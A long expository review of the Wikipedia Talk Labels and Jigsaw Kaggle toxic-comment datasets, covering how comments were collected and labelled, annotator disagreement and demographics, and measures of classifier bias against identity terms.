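# The Jigsaw Toxic Comment Classification dataset and the Wikipedia Talk Labels

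## How the comments were collected and labelled

The Wikipedia Talk Labels and the Jigsaw Toxic Comment Classification dataset are two overlapping collections of comments from English Wikipedia's discussion pages, with human judgements of how abusive each comment is. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, and Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds tools against online threats, produced the first collection in 2016 and 2017. They paid several thousand crowd workers, or annotators, to judge the comments. Jigsaw released the second collection, the Kaggle set, for the Toxic Comment Classification Challenge of 2017–2018, a contest on the data-science site Kaggle. Researchers have since used both to train and test software that detects abusive language.

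Every Wikipedia article and every user has a talk page, where editors argue over what an article should contain or leave one another messages. Cécillon, Labatut and colleagues (2020), in *WAC*, explain that a talk page works like any other wiki page, so in principle a user can add, change or delete text anywhere on it. Editors indent a reply beneath the comment it answers and sign it, but only by convention.

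Wikipedia forbids personal attacks, and its moderators can warn or block the people who write them. *Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2017), the paper that documents the Detox project, cites a Wikimedia survey in which 54% of those who had experienced harassment said they took part less in the project where it happened. Nobody could read tens of millions of comments to find out how common attacks were, who wrote them and how often moderators responded. Wikimedia and Jigsaw began Detox in 2016 to answer those questions. People would label a small fraction of the comments, and a classifier trained on those labels would score the rest. Ellery Wulczyn, a Wikimedia data scientist, told VICE at the time that the machine learning was not new and that the advantage was scale. Wulczyn was also "very wary" of letting such a model make decisions automatically, but saw it as a possible aid for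 sorting incidents.

### From page histories to comments

Wulczyn and colleagues collected comments from the revision history of talk pages, the complete series of saved versions of each page, in a public copy of English Wikipedia dated 13 January 2016. They compared each version with the one before it and treated whatever text the edit had added as a comment. This let them include comments that were later deleted. Copying the talk pages as they stood on a given day would have missed many of the comments of most interest, since editors quickly remove attacks and many users clear comments from their own talk pages after reading them.

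A weakness of this method is that an edit and a comment are not quite the same thing. When someone reworks an old comment, the added words become a new "comment". Cécillon and colleagues point out that an editor may also reply in several conversations and save once, which merges separate posts into a single item.

This first pass gave 95.1 million comments. Removing those from bot accounts left 75.7 million. Many of these were routine notices that editors had pasted from templates, nearly all on user talk pages. Filtering out these notices left 63.4 million comments from 2004 to 2015.

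### The question and the annotators

The annotators worked through Crowdflower, a platform for small paid tasks. They saw the plain text of a comment and the question "Does the comment contain a personal attack or harassment?" They could answer that it attacked the recipient, attacked a third party, reported or quoted an attack, contained another kind of attack, or contained none. The published analysis distinguishes only between attack and no attack. Wulczyn and colleagues had tried several wordings of the question on 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced the most agreement. This is a sensible way to get consistent answers, but the wording that produces the most agreement may not be the one that best captures Wikipedia's policy.

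Annotators first had to answer ten test questions, drawn from a pool balanced between attacks and harmless comments. Only those who got at least 70% right could continue, a low bar that excluded roughly the worst 2% of contributors. During the work itself, one in ten questions was an unannounced test question. At least ten annotators judged every comment. Wulczyn and colleagues then discarded the answers of any worker who had marked the same comment as both an attack and harmless, and dropped comments that most workers had flagged as not being in English.

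The researchers settled on ten judgements per comment because experiments showed little benefit from more. They acknowledge that they know little about the 4,053 people who took part. These annotators' idea of a personal attack may differ from that of the Wikipedia community.

### Two samples

Wulczyn and colleagues first drew a random sample of 37,611 comments from the whole corpus. The majority of annotators judged 0.9% of these to be attacks, too few for a classifier to learn much from. So the researchers added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, taking five comments from around each block. Of these, 16.9% were attacks. The combined set has 115,737 comments, of which 11.7% are attacks.

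By these figures, the random sample contributed only about 340 of some 13,500 attacks. Nearly all the attacks in the data therefore come from people whom moderators had blocked at some point. If attackers who were never blocked write differently, a classifier trained on these comments has had few examples of their writing to learn from.

The enriched mix also affects how one should read a classifier's results, and a few definitions are needed to see why. A classifier gives each comment a score, and its user picks a threshold above which a comment counts as flagged. *Recall* is the share of real attacks that the classifier flags. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless comments that it flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged comments that really are attacks. If π is the proportion of attacks in the material, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

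precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

Precision thus depends on how common attacks are, even if the classifier does not change. Wulczyn and colleagues chose a threshold at which there were roughly as many missed attacks as false alarms on random comments, so the number of flags gives a fair estimate of the number of attacks. At that threshold, recall was 0.63 and the false positive rate was 0.0034. The table applies those two rates to 100,000 comments of each kind.

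| | Random comments (0.9% attacks) | Labelled mix (11.7% attacks) |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks present | 900 | 11,700 |
| Attacks flagged | 567 | 7,371 |
| False alarms | 337 | 300 |
| Precision | 0.63 | 0.96 |

The same classifier looks almost faultless on the labelled mix, but more than a third of its flags are wrong on ordinary Wikipedia traffic. This comparison assumes that recall and the false positive rate are the same in both, which is a simplification. Attacks posted around the time of a block may be cruder and easier to catch, and the harmless comments there come from people in the middle of a quarrel, so they may be easier to mistake for attacks. But at the same recall, the false positive rate on the labelled mix would have to rise nearly fifteenfold to lower precision to 0.63, its level on ordinary traffic.

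Most published results on these data use a different measure, the *AUC* (area under the curve), which is the probability that a classifier scores a random attack above a random harmless comment. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because the AUC compares one attack with one harmless comment at a time, it doesn't depend on the ratio of attacks to harmless comments. A classifier can therefore have a high AUC and still produce the 337 false alarms in the table.

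Wulczyn and colleagues also used AUC to test whether the classifier could stand in for people. They collected twenty judgements on each of 8,000 comments, treated ten of them as the truth, and measured how well other annotators or the classifier predicted it. A single annotator reached an AUC of 0.885, three pooled annotators 0.955, five 0.971, and the classifier 0.972. On a second measure, which compares the classifier's ranking of comments with the share of annotators who saw an attack, the classifier did better than three annotators but worse than five. The paper therefore claimed only that the model was as good as three crowd workers.

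### What the classifier found in 2015

After scoring every comment with the classifier, Wulczyn and colleagues analysed those from 2015, about 2.2 million. They first used labelled data to check that the classifier's estimates of attack rates agreed with human ones within subgroups such as logged-in and anonymous authors.

Anonymous users, whom Wikipedia identifies only by an internet address, wrote attacks in 3.1% of their comments, compared with 0.5% for registered users. But registered users wrote about ten times as many comments, so they still accounted for more than half of all attacks. Almost 80% of attacks came from over 9,000 users who had each written fewer than five attacks, although 34 users with more than 20 each wrote nearly 9%. Attacks also clustered together. Of the comments immediately before and after an attack, 15.6% were also attacks, compared with 0.7% around other comments.

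Moderators responded to few of the attacks. Within seven days, a warning or block followed 11.3% of the comments that the classifier had flagged. Since only 63% of flags are correct, Wulczyn and colleagues divided by 0.63 and estimated that 17.9% of true attacks were followed by a warning or block. That correction assumes that no false alarm led to a warning or block, so the real figure for flagged attacks is, if anything, lower. The calculation also leaves out attacks that the classifier missed.

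### The three Talk Labels datasets

The project published its human judgements on Figshare, a repository for research data, as three *Wikipedia Talk Labels* datasets covering personal attacks, aggression and toxicity. The records for attacks and toxicity each list more than 100,000 comments, judgements from several annotators per comment, and some demographic data about the annotators. The judgements are in a separate file from the comments, with one row per annotator and comment, and a revision number links the two files. Anyone can therefore see the individual votes, which is unusual for data of this size, and study where annotators disagreed.

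The attack and aggression sets contain the same 115,864 comments. The toxicity set has 159,686, and Cécillon and colleagues count 77,000 comments that appear in all three. Annotators judged attack as yes or no. For aggression and toxicity, they also gave a rating on a numerical scale. The toxicity scale rates a comment's contribution to the conversation on five points: −2 (very toxic), −1 (toxic), 0 (neither), +1 (healthy) and +2 (very healthy). Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion.

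In practice, the aggression set adds little to the attack set. *Deep Learning for User Comment Moderation* (2017) reports a correlation of 0.97 between the share of annotators who labelled a comment an attack and the share who labelled it aggressive, and therefore omits the aggression set.

Most users of the data reduce the votes to a majority label, a single yes or no per comment, but papers that cite the same dataset can use different labels. *Neural Character-based Composition Models for Abuse Detection* (2018) requires more than half of the annotators to agree, and so counts 13,590 attacks (11.7%) and 15,362 toxic comments (9.6%). Cécillon and colleagues report 13.4% and 11.5% for the same files, perhaps because they treat ties differently. *Towards non-toxic landscapes* (2019) uses a different rule, under which a comment is toxic if at least three annotators rated it toxic and toxic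 ratings outnumber healthy ones. A comment with three votes for "toxic" and seven for "neither" is therefore labelled toxic, even though most of its annotators did not rate it toxic.

### The Kaggle set

For the 2017–2018 competition, Jigsaw asked for a model that could tell kinds of toxicity apart better than the models then behind Perspective API, its public scoring service. The competition text, preserved in the GitHub repository *toxic comments classification*, explains that some platforms may tolerate profanity but not other kinds of abuse. Each comment has a yes-or-no value for each of six labels, and several or none can be yes.

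Larochelle and Khoury (2020), in *Generalisation of Cyberbullying Detection*, give the totals below. The percentages are shares of the 223,549 comments with usable labels.

| Label | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| toxic | 21,384 | 9.6% |
| severe toxic | 1,962 | 0.9% |
| obscene | 12,140 | 5.4% |
| threat | 689 | 0.3% |
| insult | 11,304 | 5.1% |
| identity hate | 2,117 | 0.9% |

The training file has 159,571 rows. Only 63,978 rows in the test file counted towards the contest score. Kaggle published the test labels after the contest, with −1 in every row that had not counted. The loading script by Hugging Face (2020), a company that hosts models and datasets, drops those rows. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) still describes the test labels as withheld, so it splits the training file into new parts and tests on 1,500 comments. At the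 usual frequency of threats, a sample of that size contains four or five. Results on custom splits like this one are not comparable with results on the official test rows.

A competitor's score was the AUC for each label, averaged over the six, so rare labels counted as much as common ones. *Hate, Obscenity, and Insults* (2021) counts 478 threats in the training file, which leaves 211 among the scored test rows, and a sixth of the final score depended on how a model ranked those 211. Mulyukov, Sheng and colleagues report in *Toxic Comment Classification Challenge* that more than 4,500 participants entered and that the winner scored 0.9885 on the private leaderboard, which decided the contest. Their own score of 0.9858 placed 1,074th. Another participant's write-up, *Kaggle* (2018), reports about 0.987 for the best single model and about 0.982 for a simple word-statistics classifier. That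 simple classifier scored less than 0.01 below the winner, and AUC is insensitive to how rare abuse is in real discussions.

How Jigsaw arrived at the six labels is only partly documented. According to the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning project, a label of 1 means that the majority of annotators assigned it. In the text for a later competition, Jigsaw confirmed that it had used majority votes and acknowledged that this discards information. Neither source gives the wording of the questions for the five narrower labels, the number of annotators who answered them, or the treatment of ties. Larochelle and Khoury complained in 2020 that the procedure was "not described", and the corresponding fields on the Hugging Face dataset page are blank. Around a thousand training comments carry one of the narrower labels without being marked toxic, which suggests that a separate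 vote decided each label. The Kaggle set, unlike the Talk Labels, does not include the individual votes needed to check this.

The overlap with the Talk Labels is also unclear. On its *Research* page, Jigsaw describes the competition data as about 160,000 comments rated by 5,000 crowd workers and also available on Figshare as the toxicity labels. The Figshare set has 159,686 comments, of which a majority of raters labelled 15,362 toxic. The Kaggle training file has 159,571, of which 15,294 are labelled toxic. The training file is most likely the Figshare toxicity set with some cleaning and five added labels, but this is inferred from the totals and doesn't cover the test file. The Kaggle files identify comments by strings of letters and digits instead of Wikipedia's revision numbers, so confirming the overlap would require matching the comment texts.

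The Kaggle set and the personal-attack set certainly share some comments. Larochelle and Khoury report that, after the contest launched, the organisers realised that part of their test data was already public in the personal-attack set. They moved those comments into the training file and, on 30 January 2018, changed the scoring rule, citing changes to the dataset. This fixed the problem for the competition, but a model trained on the Kaggle set and tested on the attack set will be tested on some of its own training data.

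Hugging Face lists the labels as CC0, meaning free of any restriction, and the comment text as subject to Wikipedia's share-alike licence. TensorFlow lists both as CC0. Hugging Face's account is more plausible, because the text belongs to the editors who wrote it and Jigsaw could not waive their terms.

People often confuse the Kaggle set with Civil Comments, which Jigsaw used for its next competition in 2019. Civil Comments contains no Wikipedia text. According to TensorFlow, its comments come from about 50 English-language news sites that used the Civil Comments commenting tool between 2015 and 2017. It has about two million comments, roughly nine times as many as the labelled part of the Kaggle set. Each label is the fraction of annotators who chose it, and about a quarter of the comments also have labels for the social groups they mention. The Kaggle set has neither kind of label. The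 names add to the confusion because both datasets are called "Jigsaw toxicity" and TensorFlow has renamed the Kaggle columns to match those of Civil Comments, so "identity hate" appears there as "identity attack".

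## What the annotators' records show about disagreement

The Talk Labels keep every annotator's vote, so researchers can measure how often people disagreed and look for patterns in who disagreed. Wulczyn and colleagues measured agreement on the attack question with Krippendorff's alpha, which suits data where different people judge different, overlapping sets of comments. The formula is

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ.

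For a yes-or-no question, Dₒ is the share of pairs of annotators who gave different answers about the same comment. Dₑ is the share of pairs that would differ if the answers were shuffled at random among the comments. Perfect agreement gives an alpha of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

The attack labels have an alpha of 0.45. If 17% of all votes are for "attack", which is close to the real share, two votes drawn at random would differ 2 × 0.17 × 0.83 = 28.2% of the time. An alpha of 0.45 means that two votes on the same comment differ 0.55 × 28.2%, or about 16% of the time. Two annotators therefore agree on about 84% of comments, compared with 72% by chance. Chance agreement is high because most comments are plainly harmless. Wulczyn and colleagues describe their result as in line with other crowdsourced studies of abuse.

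### What a majority label discards

A majority vote gives the same label to a comment that six of ten annotators call an attack and one that all ten do. Wulczyn and colleagues tried keeping the distribution of labels instead, so that seven votes out of ten become 0.7 rather than 1. A classifier trained on these distributions predicts the share of annotators who would call a comment an attack, whereas one trained on majority labels predicts the probability that most of them would.

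They trained four types of classifier on each kind of label. Two used logistic regression, which adds up weights for features of the text, and two were small neural networks. The features were either words and word pairs or sequences of up to five characters. The table gives the AUC, measured against the majority label, and the rank correlation between the classifier's scores and the share of annotators who saw an attack.

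| Classifier | AUC, majority labels | AUC, distributions | Rank correlation, majority labels | Rank correlation, distributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, words | 0.946 | 0.956 | 0.532 | 0.652 |
| Logistic regression, characters | 0.962 | 0.962 | 0.592 | 0.667 |
| Neural network, words | 0.953 | 0.962 | 0.561 | 0.663 |
| Neural network, characters | 0.959 | 0.966 | 0.588 | 0.682 |

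The large rise in rank correlation is unsurprising, since a classifier trained on majority labels isn't trained on the shares that this measure tests. The AUC results are more interesting, because they show that training on the distributions also helps to predict the majority's answer. For the best type of classifier, the character-based neural network, AUC rose from 0.9590 to 0.9659, so it ranked a harmless comment above an attack in about 17% fewer pairs. But for character-based logistic regression the gain was only 0.0006, and Wulczyn and colleagues give no margins of error for this comparison.

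A likely reason for the gain is that majority labels train the classifier to score a comment on which annotators split six to four as confidently as one on which they all agreed. Nobody can repeat the experiment on the Kaggle set, which has only the majority labels.

### Comparing a classifier with pooled annotators

The test that found the classifier on a par with three crowd workers drew half its comments from the random sample and half from comments made around the time a user was blocked. Wulczyn and colleagues randomly split each comment's votes into two groups, using one as the truth and the average of the other as the prediction. They repeated this 25 times with new splits.

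Ten pooled annotators reached an AUC of 0.985, compared with 0.972 for the best logistic regression classifier. The classifier's rank correlation was 0.660, between the 0.648 for three annotators and the 0.711 for ten. The correlation of 0.711 shows that even two groups of ten people order the comments somewhat differently.

The AUC comparison slightly favours the classifier. One annotator can answer only yes or no, so many pairs of comments tie, and a tie counts as half a success. Three annotators together can give only four scores, whereas the classifier can give almost any number between 0 and 1.

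A more serious limit is that the predicting votes and the "true" votes come from the same pool of workers. If most of them overlook a kind of veiled insult, the truth group will mark it harmless, and a classifier that has learned to overlook it will be scored as correct. The test therefore measures how well the classifier predicts crowd workers' judgments, not how well it recognises what Wikipedia's editors would consider a personal attack. Wulczyn and colleagues also ask who should define the truth.

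High overall agreement can also hide a consistent slant. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared language models with crowd labels on 1.25 million Civil Comments posts. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments that did not contain "you" and 51% of those with four or more second-person words. A single crowd rater flagged 6% and 10%. Replies deep in a thread address other people more often, so Haiku's labels made toxicity appear to rise with depth, although it fell slightly by the crowd's labels. In a further comparison where all labellers flagged the same number of comments, Haiku agreed with the crowd better than Google's Gemma 3 did, but Gemma got the direction of this trend right and Haiku got it wrong.

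### Which annotators flagged more

Many annotators gave their gender, age, education and first language. Liu, Thekinen and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing*, divided them into two groups by each characteristic. For the comments that both groups had judged, they calculated the percentage of each group's judgements that were positive.

| Annotators | Attack | Aggression | Toxicity |
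|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 15.98 | 17.74 | 12.06 |
| Women | 18.67 | 21.44 | 16.37 |
| Under 30 | 15.83 | 17.79 | 12.51 |
| Over 30 | 18.52 | 20.85 | 15.08 |
| No bachelor's degree | 17.63 | 20.28 | 15.16 |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 15.81 | 17.62 | 12.56 |
| Native English speakers | 19.95 | 23.20 | 16.93 |
| Other speakers | 14.40 | 16.08 | 11.80 |

These gaps may overlap, for instance if the native speakers also tended to be older. Liu and colleagues therefore tested all four characteristics at once with an analysis of variance, which checks whether groups differ by more than chance. They measured the share of toxic comments each annotator flagged and the share of harmless comments each let pass. Age had a significant effect on both measures in all three datasets. Gender and language had significant effects in most cases, and education had none. The raw gap in toxicity labels is about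 as wide for education as for age, so education is probably correlated with some other characteristic in this workforce.

Nobody knows the true labels, so Liu and colleagues used majority labels instead. This makes the largest group's view the standard. *Like trainer, like bot?* (Binns, Veale and colleagues, 2017) reports that about 56% of annotators in the toxicity data were men and 29% were women. Where women flag a comment and men do not, the majority label will usually match the men's votes, and the analysis will count the women's votes as mistakes. The analysis can show that groups judge differently, but not which group judges better.

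### A contradiction over gender

Binns and colleagues studied annotators' gender in the toxicity data four years before Liu and colleagues. They found slightly less agreement among women (an alpha of 0.468) than among men (0.494). They also trained ten classifiers on women's ratings, ten on men's and ten on a mixture, and tested each on comments outside its training data.

The classifiers trained on men's ratings caught 46% of the comments that men considered toxic and 42% of those that women did. The classifiers trained on women's ratings caught 47% and 43%, respectively. Whose ratings a classifier learned from therefore made little difference, but both kinds did worse when women's ratings were the standard.

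The classifiers were about equally good at passing harmless comments in both tests, but they more often missed comments that women found toxic. Binns and colleagues call this unfair to women because the classifiers produce more false positives against women's judgements, a description their own figures don't support. Some of the gap may be noise. Fewer women than men had rated each comment, and Binns and colleagues drew ten ratings per comment with repeats allowed, so a "women's" score often consisted of one or two people's ratings counted several times.

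Binns and colleagues also report that women found comments less toxic than men did, citing an average score that was 0.043 lower for women. But on the released scale, −2 means very toxic and +2 means very healthy, so a lower score means *more* toxic. If Binns and colleagues misread the sign, their result agrees with that of Liu and colleagues, who found in the same data that women rated comments as more toxic than men did.

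They do not state whether they reversed the scale before averaging, but the size of the gap suggests a misread sign. Both studies used only comments that men and women had both rated, and Liu and colleagues found that women's toxic share was 4.31 percentage points higher. If each of those extra judgements was a "toxic" (−1) where a man would have chosen "neither" (0), the women's average would be 0.043 lower, which is the same size as the reported difference. The match could be a coincidence, and both findings would be true if women chose both "toxic" and "healthy" more often than men, but a misread sign is the simpler explanation.

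*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) nevertheless repeats the claim and credits it to Wulczyn and colleagues, who did not compare men and women.

### Missing context and doubtful labels

Annotators saw each comment without the surrounding discussion, although "Great argument!" can be praise or sarcasm depending on what came before. In *Toxicity Detection* (2020), Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues gave 250 Wikipedia comments to two groups of crowd workers and collected three judgements per comment from each group. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the discussion's title and the previous comment.

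The label differed between the groups for 13 comments, or 5.2%. Nine were labelled toxic only with context, and four only without it. Context may not have caused all 13 differences, because two groups of three people would disagree on some comments even if they saw the same thing. There are also too few cases to tell whether context makes a toxic label more likely. If both directions were equally likely, nine or more of the 13 would be labelled toxic only with context about 13% of the time.

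A larger experiment gives stronger evidence. Workers labelled 0.6% of 10,000 comments as toxic when shown them without context, and 1.5% of a different 10,000 when shown them with it. If judgements made in context are better, labels made without it miss a lot of abuse on ordinary talk pages.

Giving classifiers the previous comment did not consistently improve their performance. Perspective API's AUC rose from 0.793 to 0.819, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit, because the set used for testing had only 151 toxic comments and each test included a fifth of them. A follow-up, *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021), reports that Perspective made larger errors on posts whose ratings depended more on context. It suggests that the benefit of context may be visible only among such posts,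 which are rare.

Some labels look wrong even without more context. In *Challenges for Toxic Comment Classification* (2018), van Aken, Risch and colleagues combined several classifiers on the Kaggle set, examined the errors that remained by hand, and listed inconsistent labels among the main causes. *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* (2023) applies a similar analysis to two other datasets, in which classifiers had to pick out the toxic words. It classes the label as doubtful in 40.9% of the sampled errors on one dataset and 23.5% on the other.

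Bad labels are likely to collect among a classifier's apparent errors, so such percentages do not mean that a quarter or more of all labels are bad. A researcher who doubts a label is also just one more annotator, and the instructions they follow can change their answer. In *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?*, Arhin, Baldini and colleagues (2021) relabelled 100 comments from a "Jigsaw" dataset, which appears to be Civil Comments given its 1.8 million comments and fractional labels. They labelled each comment under both a strict rule, by which certain words alone make a comment offensive, and a relaxed rule that allows for harmless uses of those words. The strict labels differed much more from the original ones than the relaxed labels did.

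### Raters from the groups under discussion

The Talk Labels don't include annotators' race or sexual orientation, so the evidence on these comes from other data. Goyal and colleagues had three pools of Americans rate 25,500 comments from the Civil Comments dataset. One pool was African American, one was LGBTQ, and the control pool was neither. Each pool gave five ratings per comment. Two-thirds of the comments were sampled from those that mentioned one of the two groups.

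Average differences between the pools were small. The control pool's odds of giving a more toxic rating were 0.957 times those of the LGBTQ pool and did not differ significantly from those of the African American pool. The differences were larger for threats, where the control pool's odds were 0.820 times those of the LGBTQ pool and 0.714 times those of the African American pool.

Overall averages hide disagreements between rater pools that cancel out. On about 12% of comments, the control pool's mean toxicity rating differed from that of the African American or LGBTQ pool by at least one point on a four-point scale, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. Of these comments, 71% mentioned an identity group, compared with about half of the comments on which the pools' means were equal. In one extreme case, four of five control raters marked the comment "I feel the same fear for the gay members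 of my family" as toxic, but no LGBTQ raters did. Some of the 12% is ordinary variation, but Goyal and colleagues do not report how often two sets of five raters from the same pool would differ by a full point.

Group differences persist in newer data. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected about 40,000 ratings of 6,822 machine-written posts about eight groups. Three members of the targeted group and three outsiders rated each post, and the two sets of raters disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Outsiders more often saw harm where group members did not, especially in posts about women, LGBTQ people and Jews, but the reverse was more common in posts about Asians. Alpha ranged from 0.30 to 0.47 depending on the group, so agreement was no better than in the 2017 attack data.

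Suvarna and colleagues treat the targeted group's answers as correct partly because of the question they asked, which was whether a post would be toxic *to the target group*. Outsiders had to guess at other people's reactions. The Wikipedia annotators rated how likely a comment was to make "you" leave a discussion, and no group has special authority on that question.

### Error or difference of judgement

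One way to read these disagreements is as error. Each comment has a true label, annotators sometimes get it wrong, and the task is to recover it from their votes. Liu and colleagues built a statistical model on this assumption. Each annotator has some probability of flagging a toxic comment and some probability of passing a harmless one, and both depend partly on the annotator's demographic groups. Let p be the probability that a comment is toxic judging by its text, a the probability of the observed votes if it is toxic, and b their probability if it is harmless. The probability that the comment is toxic, given the votes, is then

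ap / (ap + b(1 − p)).

The model alternates between estimating the labels in this way and using them to improve its estimates of the annotators and the text classifier. Its labels can differ from the majority vote. Suppose ten annotators each flag 70% of toxic comments and 5% of harmless ones, and p is 0.1. If four of them vote "toxic", the comment has an 81% chance of being toxic, because four false alarms on one harmless comment would be very unusual.

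This reading explains careless answers well, and perhaps the gap between native and other speakers, since people can't flag an insult they don't recognise. It is less convincing for age and gender. Older annotators and women may be quicker to leave a hostile discussion, in which case a split vote accurately records how people would react. On this second reading, the distribution of labels is the right label, and a model that corrects for group "bias" removes part of what the question was meant to measure.

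The gains from pooling annotators do not show whether disagreement comes from mistakes or from real differences of opinion. Averaging more votes cancels out mistakes, but it also gives a steadier estimate of opinion in a divided population.

Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026), in *ToxiREX*, tried to separate the causes of disagreement directly. Their annotators reviewed 47 English Reddit comments that they had agreed were potentially toxic but had often interpreted differently. Depending on the question, they judged that 2% to 21% of the answers were due to error alone, up to 34% were different but compatible, and up to 19% reflected a real difference in perspective. Error and real differences in perspective therefore both have some support as explanations, although people reviewing their own disagreements may be generous about what counts as a defensible view.

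The balance between mistakes and real differences of opinion probably varies between the Wikipedia datasets too. A minority vote is more likely to be a mistake in the attack labels, because whether a comment attacks someone depends largely on what it says. The toxicity labels record whether a comment would drive a reader away, which depends on the reader. Testing this would require asking the same annotators about the same comments some weeks later to see whether their answers changed, but the Talk Labels hold only one judgement per person for each comment.

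## Controlled tests of bias against identity terms

Early classifiers trained on the Wikipedia comments gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) traced the problem to identity terms, which are words such as "gay", "Muslim" or "deaf" that name a social group. The researchers, all at Jigsaw, trained their model on 127,820 talk-page comments and kept another 31,866 for testing, for a total of 159,686, which matches the size of the toxicity set in the Talk Labels.

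### Why the word "gay" raised the score

"Gay" appears in 3% of the toxic comments in the training data but in only 0.5% of all comments. If 9.6% of comments are toxic, as in the test set, Bayes' rule gives the share of comments containing the word that are toxic:

P(toxic | "gay") = P("gay" | toxic) × P(toxic) / P("gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58.

About 640 training comments contain "gay", and about 370 of them are toxic. A classifier that labeled all of these comments toxic based on that word alone would be right more than half the time. The toxic share is very different for other terms.

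| Term | Share of toxic comments with the term | Share of all comments with the term | Implied toxic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| white | 0.9% | 0.7% | 12% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 9% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |
| bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% | 3% |

The published frequencies are rounded, so the last column is approximate, and the figures for the rarest terms are based on a few dozen comments. But the difference between "gay" and "atheist" is too large to be due to rounding. A comment with "atheist" is about as likely to be toxic as any other, so the word is almost useless to a classifier for predicting toxicity.

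The classifier could learn this bias even if the annotators made no mistakes. People on talk pages often use "gay" as an insult, and the labels may record that correctly. But the training data contain only about 270 harmless comments with the word, too few to make the classifier learn which surrounding words separate an insult from a plain statement.

### Adding harmless examples

Dixon and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the balance of the training data. They added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected terms, assuming that published articles are rarely toxic. People who checked 1,000 passages judged 99.5% of them non-toxic. For each term, they added enough passages to bring the toxic share of examples containing it down to the dataset average. They did this separately for each range of comment length because toxic comments tend to be short. Based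 on the frequencies above, "gay" alone needed about 3,200 extra non-toxic examples.

They compared this balanced model with a baseline that had no added text and a control that had 4,620 random article passages added. All three used the same type of neural network, and the researchers trained each ten times because results vary from run to run.

The test uses sentence templates filled with each of about 50 identity terms, which gives 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. A harmless template reads "I am a [term] person, ask me anything", and a toxic one reads "[term] people are gross and universally terrible". Only the term changes within a template, so any difference in score must come from the term.

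To sum up the differences, Dixon and colleagues defined the *false positive equality difference*:

Σₜ |FPR − FPRₜ|.

Here FPR is the false positive rate on all the template sentences and FPRₜ is the rate on those with term t. The sum is zero if the classifier flags harmless sentences at the same rate whichever term they contain. A matching sum uses false negative rates, the shares of toxic sentences that the classifier misses.

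| Training data | Equality difference, false positives | Equality difference, false negatives | AUC on template sentences | AUC on ordinary comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 74.13 | 36.73 | 0.952 | 0.960 |
| With random passages | 77.72 | 36.91 | 0.946 | 0.957 |
| With balanced passages | 52.94 | 30.73 | 0.960 | 0.959 |

The published figures presumably add up all ten training runs, since two rates can differ by at most 1 and one model's sum over about 50 terms therefore cannot reach 74. If so, the false positive rate for a term differed from the overall rate by an average of about 15 percentage points in the baseline and about 11 in the balanced model.

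Balancing therefore removed a little under 30% of the unevenness, while adding random passages removed none. This is good evidence that the imbalance helped cause the bias, though much of the bias remained.

The AUC on ordinary comments barely changed, which Dixon and colleagues present as evidence that the correction did no harm. It also means that a test on ordinary comments would hardly have revealed the bias, because at the frequencies above, only about 160 of the 31,866 test comments contain "gay".

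### Pinned AUC and its replacements

The equality differences depend on the chosen threshold. Dixon and colleagues also wanted a measure for people who use the raw scores, for instance to sort comments for review. AUC needs no threshold, but it can miss this kind of bias. Their example is an imaginary classifier that gives higher scores to all comments containing "short", toxic or not, than to comments containing "tall" or "average". Within each group, toxic comments still usually score higher than harmless ones, so the AUC is 0.93 for all three. Across the combined data it falls to 0.79, because harmless "short" comments score higher than many toxic "tall" or "average" comments. The combined AUC does not show which group caused the drop.

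*Pinned AUC* mixes the comments about one group with an equal number drawn from the whole dataset, and calculates the AUC of the mixture. The affected group, "short", scores lowest at 0.79, while "tall" and "average" both score 0.84. Those two also fall well below 0.93 because the general sample in their mixtures includes "short" comments.

Two years later, the same team withdrew its support for pinned AUC in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019). They deleted half the harmless "gay" sentences from the template set and retested the first version of Perspective API. Its pinned AUC for "gay" rose from 0.87 to 0.91, although the classifier had not changed.

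This happens because pinned AUC averages four comparisons, weighted by the number of pairs in each. One compares harmless sentences about the group with toxic sentences from the general sample, and this is where the bias against "gay" shows up. This comparison makes up a quarter of all pairs in a balanced test but only about 17% when half the harmless "gay" sentences are removed, so the bias affects the score less. Real comments about different groups are rarely equally toxic, which makes pinned AUC unreliable outside artificial test sets.

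Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, therefore report the comparisons separately:

- *Subgroup AUC* compares toxic and harmless comments about the same group. A low value means that the classifier cannot tell them apart.
- *BPSN AUC* (background positive, subgroup negative) compares harmless comments about the group with toxic comments from the rest of the data. A low value warns of false positives.
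- *BNSP AUC* (background negative, subgroup positive) compares toxic comments about the group with harmless comments from the rest. A low value warns of missed abuse.

They also introduced *average equality gaps*, which compare harmless comments only with other harmless comments, and toxic comments only with other toxic ones. The gaps can reveal a shift in scores too small to push harmless comments above toxic ones.

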